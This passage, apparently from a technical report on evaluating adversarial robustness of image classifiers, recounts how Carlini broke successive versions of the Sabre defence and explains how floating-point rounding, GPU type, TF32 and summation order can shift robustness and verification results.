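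The cause was one line of code that wrapped Sabre's filter in BPDA. The filter already had useful gradients, but BPDA treated it as if it changed nothing and so replaced the real gradient with a much worse one. When Carlini removed the wrapper, robust accuracy fell to 0% on CIFAR-10, and to 0% on MNIST with 100 attack steps. Diallo and Patras accepted that the attack worked and changed the defence, but Carlini broke each new version with another small edit.

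| Version | Accuracy under the supplied attack | Carlini's edit | CIFAR-10 after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93%, as published | Remove the BPDA wrapper | 0% |
| Second, with rounding | Not stated | Add BPDA around the rounding | 0% |
| Third, May 2024 | About 90% | Skip the rounding during the attack | 0% |
| Fourth, June 2024 | 100% | Reverse the direction of each step | 4% |

The rounding in the second version was meant to have a usable gradient but had one that pointed the wrong way. For a value x, apart from a scale factor, the code computes

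floor(x) − e × x, plus 1 if x should be rounded up

where e is a small correction constant. Between jumps, the slope is −e, so increasing a colour value appears to decrease the output. PGD follows only the gradient's sign here, so even a tiny negative slope sends every step in the wrong direction. On MNIST, where the new code turned every pixel black or white, Carlini's repaired attack succeeded on 21% of images. Rounding alone, without Sabre, had held attackers to 13% in a 2017 paper. The CIFAR-10 result for this version comes from a model that Carlini trained, because no official weights were available yet.

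The third version came with official weights and rounded values to eight levels, which made the gradient exactly zero. Carlini left the rounding out while searching for adversarial examples and restored it for the final test. The fourth version dropped the rounding, although Diallo and Patras had earlier said it was necessary and that they had left it out of the first release by accident. Carlini does not know why reversing the steps works against this version, and sent the altered images to the developers, who did not check them.

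Diallo and Patras defended several of the original results. They said that Sabre filters more strongly when it detects more noise, so an attacked image can end up cleaner than an untouched one. The filter may behave this way, but robust accuracy still cannot exceed clean accuracy. They also accepted the theoretical limit of 0.5 but replied that a given attack might not find the grey image, thereby conceding that the figure measured the weakness of the attack.

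They had also described Sabre as robust to adaptive attacks, by which they meant the best of several standard attacks for each image. They considered attacks designed for Sabre itself, and attacks without gradients, to be outside the scope of the paper. Carlini answered that an adaptive attack is one designed for the particular defence, and that anyone who can compute gradients can also ignore them and use only the loss.

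Re-running the released evaluation would have reproduced the first error, because the wrapper was part of the code. An independent run of standard AutoAttack might have exposed it, since its Square Attack needs no gradients and would probably have found many adversarial examples for a model with no real robustness. But Diallo and Patras had used AutoAttack and reported that it did no better than PGD, so an independent run might also have missed the error. The third version would have failed RobustBench's entry rules, which generally exclude models with zero gradients.

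## Floating-point arithmetic and hardware

Two evaluators with correct code and the same checkpoint, images and seed can still get slightly different class scores if they use different processors. Processors round almost every result, and different processors add the same numbers in different orders, so their rounding errors differ. These errors rarely change the predicted class of an ordinary image, but an attack can magnify them because each of its many steps depends on the one before. The effect on robust accuracy is probably no larger than the effect of changing the seed, unless one run uses lower precision or the model has unreliable gradients.

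### Why the order of additions matters

Neural networks usually compute with 32-bit floating-point numbers, which have a sign, an exponent and a 23-bit fraction. This gives about seven decimal digits. The format cannot represent 16,777,217, which is 2²⁴ + 1, so adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216 again. Szász (2025) uses this gap to make a three-number sum depend on its order:

(16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0

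(16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1

In exact arithmetic, addition is associative, which means that the grouping of the terms does not affect the total. Floating-point addition is not.

Adding the same numbers in a different order usually changes only the last digit of the total, but later rounding can enlarge the difference. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, add 10.02, 0.2 and a number close to 13.1628 in two orders. The 32-bit totals differ by about 0.000002, but after rounding to 16 bits they become 23.375 and 23.391.

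Each output of a network layer is a sum of many products, often thousands. A GPU divides the sum among parallel threads and then combines their partial totals. GPUs with different numbers of compute units divide the work differently, which changes the order of the additions. In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026) computed the sum of the squares of 10,000 numbers, each equal to 0.01. The exact answer is 1. An Nvidia A100 gave 0.99999994 and the newer H100 gave 0.99999905. The difference is 15 times the spacing between neighbouring 32-bit numbers just below 1.

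Some operations use atomic additions, in which each thread adds its result to a shared total as soon as it finishes. The order of the additions depends on timing, so the total can change between two runs on the same GPU.

### Kernels, batch sizes and GPU families

A kernel is the program that a GPU runs for one operation. Software libraries have several kernels for convolution, the main operation in most image classifiers. These kernels use different formulas that would give the same result only in exact arithmetic.

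Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme (2023), in *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks*, ran the same models on 75 combinations of processor and memory, 11 of them with GPUs. The same model and input produced up to 26 different output vectors. On GPUs, the TensorFlow framework timed each available convolution algorithm once, just before the first prediction, and kept the fastest, which could depend on what else the computer was doing. In 33 runs of a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 on one GPU, TensorFlow used six sequences of algorithms, which produced four different outputs.

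Each CPU gave the same output every time, but the output varied with the type of CPU and even with the number of cores. The predicted class changed so rarely that test accuracy did not reveal the differences.

Logits can also vary with batch size, the number of images processed together. *Hardware and Software Platform Inference* (2024) reports large differences in logits between batch sizes. The paper also describes a search for images on which two GPUs disagree, and some of these images caused disagreement at only a few batch sizes. Two evaluators should therefore use the same batch size, although this alone does not make different GPUs agree.

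Run-to-run variation is avoidable on some systems. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) ran a language model ten times on each of seven types of GPU, and the ten runs on each type gave identical internal values. Two versions of the H100 and the closely related H200 also matched each other exactly, but GPUs with different architectures did not.

Results can differ between hardware manufacturers by more than rounding error. *Mind the Gap* (2025) reports that some numerically unstable inputs produced infinity on AMD and Intel hardware but "nan" on Nvidia. On AMD, one normalisation operation appeared to replace "nan" values with numbers interpolated from nearby data. A failed calculation that is obvious on one brand of GPU could therefore go unnoticed on another.

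### TF32 and other reduced-precision formats

Shorter number formats make matrix products faster but increase the rounding error.

| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Spacing of numbers just above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 11 | 52 | 0.0000000000000002 |
| 32-bit | 8 | 23 | 0.0000001 |
| TF32 | 8 | 10 | 0.001 |
| 16-bit (float16) | 5 | 10 | 0.001 |
| bfloat16 | 8 | 7 | 0.008 |

TF32 is easy to overlook because the program still stores its data as 32-bit numbers, and the GPU rounds them to lower precision only for the multiplications inside matrix products and convolutions. When *A Generative Deep Learning Approach to Stochastic Downscaling of Precipitation Forecasts* (2022), a weather study, moved from a V100 to an A100, TensorFlow began using TF32 automatically. Predictions with TF32 took about a third less time and had practically identical quality scores.

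Individual outputs can differ greatly even when their averages are similar. *AllotNet* (2026) compared the final part of a small network with a reference calculation on 100,000 inputs. Full 32-bit arithmetic on the GPU matched the reference exactly. With TF32, the largest error was 0.0485, and only 51.4% of the outputs were within 0.001 of the reference.

*Same Seed, Different Top Prediction* (2026) tested the effects of data format and matrix-product precision separately. It ran AlphaFold 3, which predicts the shapes of proteins, on a Google TPU and an Nvidia L4 GPU. With 32-bit data and the default precision for matrix products, the top-ranked prediction differed in 20.0% of comparisons. Raising the precision of the products reduced this to 0.3%, while switching from 16-bit to 32-bit data at the default precision made no clear difference. The experiment shows that "32-bit" in a log does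 not fully describe the arithmetic, although the 20% is not an estimate for image classifiers, which do a different task.

PyTorch has separate switches for TF32 in matrix products and in convolutions, and the default for matrix products has changed between versions, so an evaluation log should include both settings. Turning both off removes one difference between an A100 and a V100, which does not support TF32.

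Rounding errors are small compared with the changes an attacker may make. Rounding a colour value between 0.5 and 1 to TF32 moves it by at most 0.00024, less than a hundredth of an attack limit of 8/255. Rounding in the weights and later layers adds more error, but none of these errors is chosen to make the model misclassify the image.

### From a rounding error to a changed score

Suppose rounding changes each logit by at most d. The predicted class can change only if the highest logit leads the second by 2d or less. If the leads on 10,000 test images were spread evenly between 0 and 10, an error of d = 0.00001 would give an expected 0.02 images with a lead that small, so most likely no predictions would change. With d = 0.01, a plausible error for TF32, the expected number would be 20. Only some of those images would change class, and some changes would correct a misclassification while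 others would cause one.

Schlögl and colleagues give an example of each case. A clothing classifier labelled one image "Shirt" with the same confidence, 0.987423, on three CPUs. It labelled a borderline image "Shirt" with a confidence of 0.50000011 on two Intel CPUs, and "Coat" on an AMD CPU.

Borderline images are rare in ordinary test sets. *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices* (2020) tested one classifier on five phones and found that 0.64% of predictions were unstable for JPEG files and none for PNG files. JPEG decoding therefore probably caused the instability, not the processors' arithmetic.

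An attack is more sensitive to small numerical differences, because APGD under the L-infinity norm uses only the sign of each gradient component. Suppose the component for one colour value is 0.000000002 on the first GPU and −0.000000001 on the second. With a perturbation limit of 8/255, APGD starts with a step size of 16/255, so its first step moves the colour value to the upper end of the permitted range on the first GPU and to the lower end on the second. The colour values then differ by up to 16/255, or about 0.063, although the gradient components differed by only 0.000000003.

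The two runs then compute their next gradients on different images, so more signs can differ. APGD may also halve its step size at different points in the two runs. Under the L2 norm, APGD does not reduce the gradient to its signs, so a tiny error at first moves the image only slightly, and the runs should separate more slowly.

Even when the two runs produce different altered images, they usually agree on whether the attack succeeded, as do runs with different seeds. The outcome changes only for images near the decision boundary, where success depends on the path the attack takes.

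A different result for one image can also affect the images after it. If the image survives an attack on only one of two GPUs, AutoAttack passes it to the next attack on that GPU and drops it on the other. All later images then occupy different places in their batches. Because AutoAttack draws the random starting points for a whole batch together, these images get different starting points on the two GPUs, even with the same seed.

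### Misclassification from summation order alone

Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2025) caused misclassifications by changing only the order of additions. Their paper, *Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs*, is the most direct study of summation order and robustness, but they used graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a network rather than images.

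One experiment used a simple classifier that adds up 1,000 products and checks whether the total reaches a threshold. It ran on an H100 with 64-bit arithmetic, starting with inputs exactly on the decision boundary and moving them away in tiny steps. Over 1,000 ordinary runs, the order of the additions could change the classifier's answer for inputs up to about 0.7 billionths from the boundary. Trying every order in a constructed set increased that distance to 2.4 billionths, so the ordinary runs had missed some of the possible changes.

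For the main experiment, they trained 100 copies of each network and tested three architectures (GraphSAGE, GAT and GCN) on three standard datasets. They compared four conditions:

- a fixed order of additions
- ordinary runs with atomic additions, repeated 10,000 times
- runs alongside a second program that multiplied matrices on the same GPU, with the matrix size chosen to cause errors
- a gradient-based search for the most harmful order, on the assumption that any order could occur

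The table shows the average number of nodes, out of 500, that a ten-layer GraphSAGE network classified correctly on an H100 with 32-bit arithmetic. Here ε scales the changes to the node data and is not comparable with a limit on colour values.

| Attack on the input | Fixed order | Ordinary runs | Second program | Worst order found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 405 | 405 | 403 | 402 |
| PGD, ε = 0.01 | 326 | 326 | 313 | 309 |
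| Targeted, ε = 0.01 | 316 | 316 | 303 | 298 |
| Random noise, ε = 0.1 | 402 | 402 | 389 | 383 |

The first two columns are identical, although Shanmugavelu's team counted a node as misclassified if it was wrong in even one of the 10,000 runs. Ordinary variation therefore had almost no effect on the average score. The losses of up to 13 nodes in the third column required a search for a harmful workload, and a workload counted as successful only if it caused the error in at least 75% of 1,000 repeats. The last column is a worst-case estimate, and the orders it assumes may never occur on a real GPU.

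According to the paper's abstract, ignoring such effects can overstate robustness by up to 4.6%, a figure the text links to the targeted attack at ε = 0.01. The table does not support this figure. A drop from 316 to 303 out of 500 is 2.6 percentage points, or 4.1% of the original score. Even the worst order found lowers the score in that row by only 3.6 percentage points.

Shanmugavelu and colleagues report similar behaviour on other GPUs. In separate tests on Nvidia and AMD models, including the V100 and GH200, background work and splitting a GPU between users changed the order of atomic additions, but limiting the GPU's power did not. An evaluator who shares a GPU may therefore see more variation than one who has sole use of it. The effect is probably smaller for image classifiers than for graph networks, because graph-network software uses atomic additions by default.

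Möller, Pirch and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Inputs for Linear Algebra Backends*, altered images until the same image classifier gave a different answer with each of several mathematical libraries. They succeeded even when each colour value was restricted to the usual 256 levels. Because this was a worst-case search, it proves that conflicting predictions are possible but gives little evidence of how often they occur in an ordinary evaluation.

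### Verification results that change with the hardware

Verification tools try to prove that no permitted change to an input alters a model's answer, or to find a counterexample, such as an adversarial image. In the 2025 competition for these tools, the organisers found counterexamples that worked on one kind of hardware but failed on another. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, attribute this to rounding errors and say they had not seen it in earlier competitions.

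The results were scored twice, first with no tolerance and then with counterexamples accepted if they missed the required output by up to 0.000001. In the main track, the number of results marked as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample rose from 62 to 495. One tool accounted for 382 of the 433 additional cases. The fifth- and sixth-placed tools swapped places.

A tolerance can also make a correct proof look wrong, because a slightly looser rule may create a counterexample when no permitted input quite reaches a wrong answer. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, therefore changed the rules. The altered input must now satisfy its limits exactly, and the organisers compute the output with fixed software versions on a CPU. A counterexample that misses the required output by at most 0.0001 still earns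 full points, but it cannot be used to mark another tool's proof as wrong. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues acknowledge that the verdict on a very close case still depends on the chosen reference system.

A proof that assumes exact arithmetic may also not hold for the program that people run. Szász deliberately built networks whose accuracy varied between 98.11% and 0.11% depending on precision, batch size and whether they ran on a CPU or a GPU, and verification tools missed the problem. Le and Cao (2026) report in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* that 3% of the tools' verdicts were wrong on a 2025 benchmark that targets floating-point errors.

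The same problem can arise when an evaluator checks saved adversarial images on a second GPU. Images from FAB are the most likely to fail, because they tend to lie just past the decision boundary. If such an image is classified correctly on the second GPU, the evaluator should look at the gap between the two highest logits. A gap of about 0.00001 suggests rounding, while a gap of 1 suggests different weights or preprocessing.

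### How far AutoAttack scores are likely to move

No published study appears to have measured AutoAttack scores for one checkpoint on several GPU types or at several precisions. For ordinary robust models at full 32-bit precision, the known effect of the seed gives a rough upper estimate of how much rounding differences change the score. At worst, a rounding difference changes the attack's path much as a new random starting point would, without making the attack systematically stronger or weaker.

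In the seed tests by Croce and colleagues, the largest standard deviation was 1.8 images on a CIFAR test set, so a gap of more than about five images (0.05 points) between two runs would be unusual. On ImageNet, the corresponding figure is one or two images out of 5,000. Melamed and colleagues found much larger gaps on ImageNet, of 13 to 20 images, so library-dependent resizing explains them better than GPU arithmetic does.

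This estimate assumes that the seed tests are typical and that both runs use the same precision. An evaluator could test it by running AutoAttack with two seeds on each of two GPUs and comparing the results image by image. Based on the run time on a V100, the four runs would take roughly six and a half GPU hours for the ImageNet ResNet-18.

The estimate may fail for models with masked gradients. In the k-winners-take-all network, a rounding error can make the output jump. Precision can also change the strength of a cross-entropy attack on a model with very large logits. With logits of 500, 300 and 100, for example, the gradient rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic but not in 64-bit, where APGD can still use its sign.

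### What deterministic settings fix

Deterministic settings make the software use operations that give the same result every time. With a fixed seed, batch size and software version, they can make repeated runs identical on one type of GPU. They also prevent the variation that Schlögl and colleagues traced to timing tests, provided the software no longer uses those tests to choose its convolution algorithms.

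Deterministic settings do not guarantee the same results on different types of GPU. Srivastava and colleagues trained the same network on an A40, a Titan XP and an RTX 2080 Ti with the same software, seed and deterministic settings, and the results still diverged. A deterministic kernel always adds numbers in the same order on one GPU, but another GPU may add them in a different order because it uses a different kernel or divides the work differently.

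They calculated in 64-bit arithmetic and rounded to 32 bits after each operation, such as a convolution. This removes most differences, but two GPUs can still produce values on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. The first GPU's program therefore records which way it rounded in doubtful cases, and the second copies those decisions. With this method, they trained a ResNet-50 to exactly the same weights on all three GPUs.

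Such exact agreement is rarely worth the effort for a robustness score. If results from two GPUs differ on only a few images, an evaluator can re-run the attack on those images in 64-bit arithmetic, using the same starting points on both machines. Rounding errors are then about 500 million times smaller, so any remaining difference probably has another cause.
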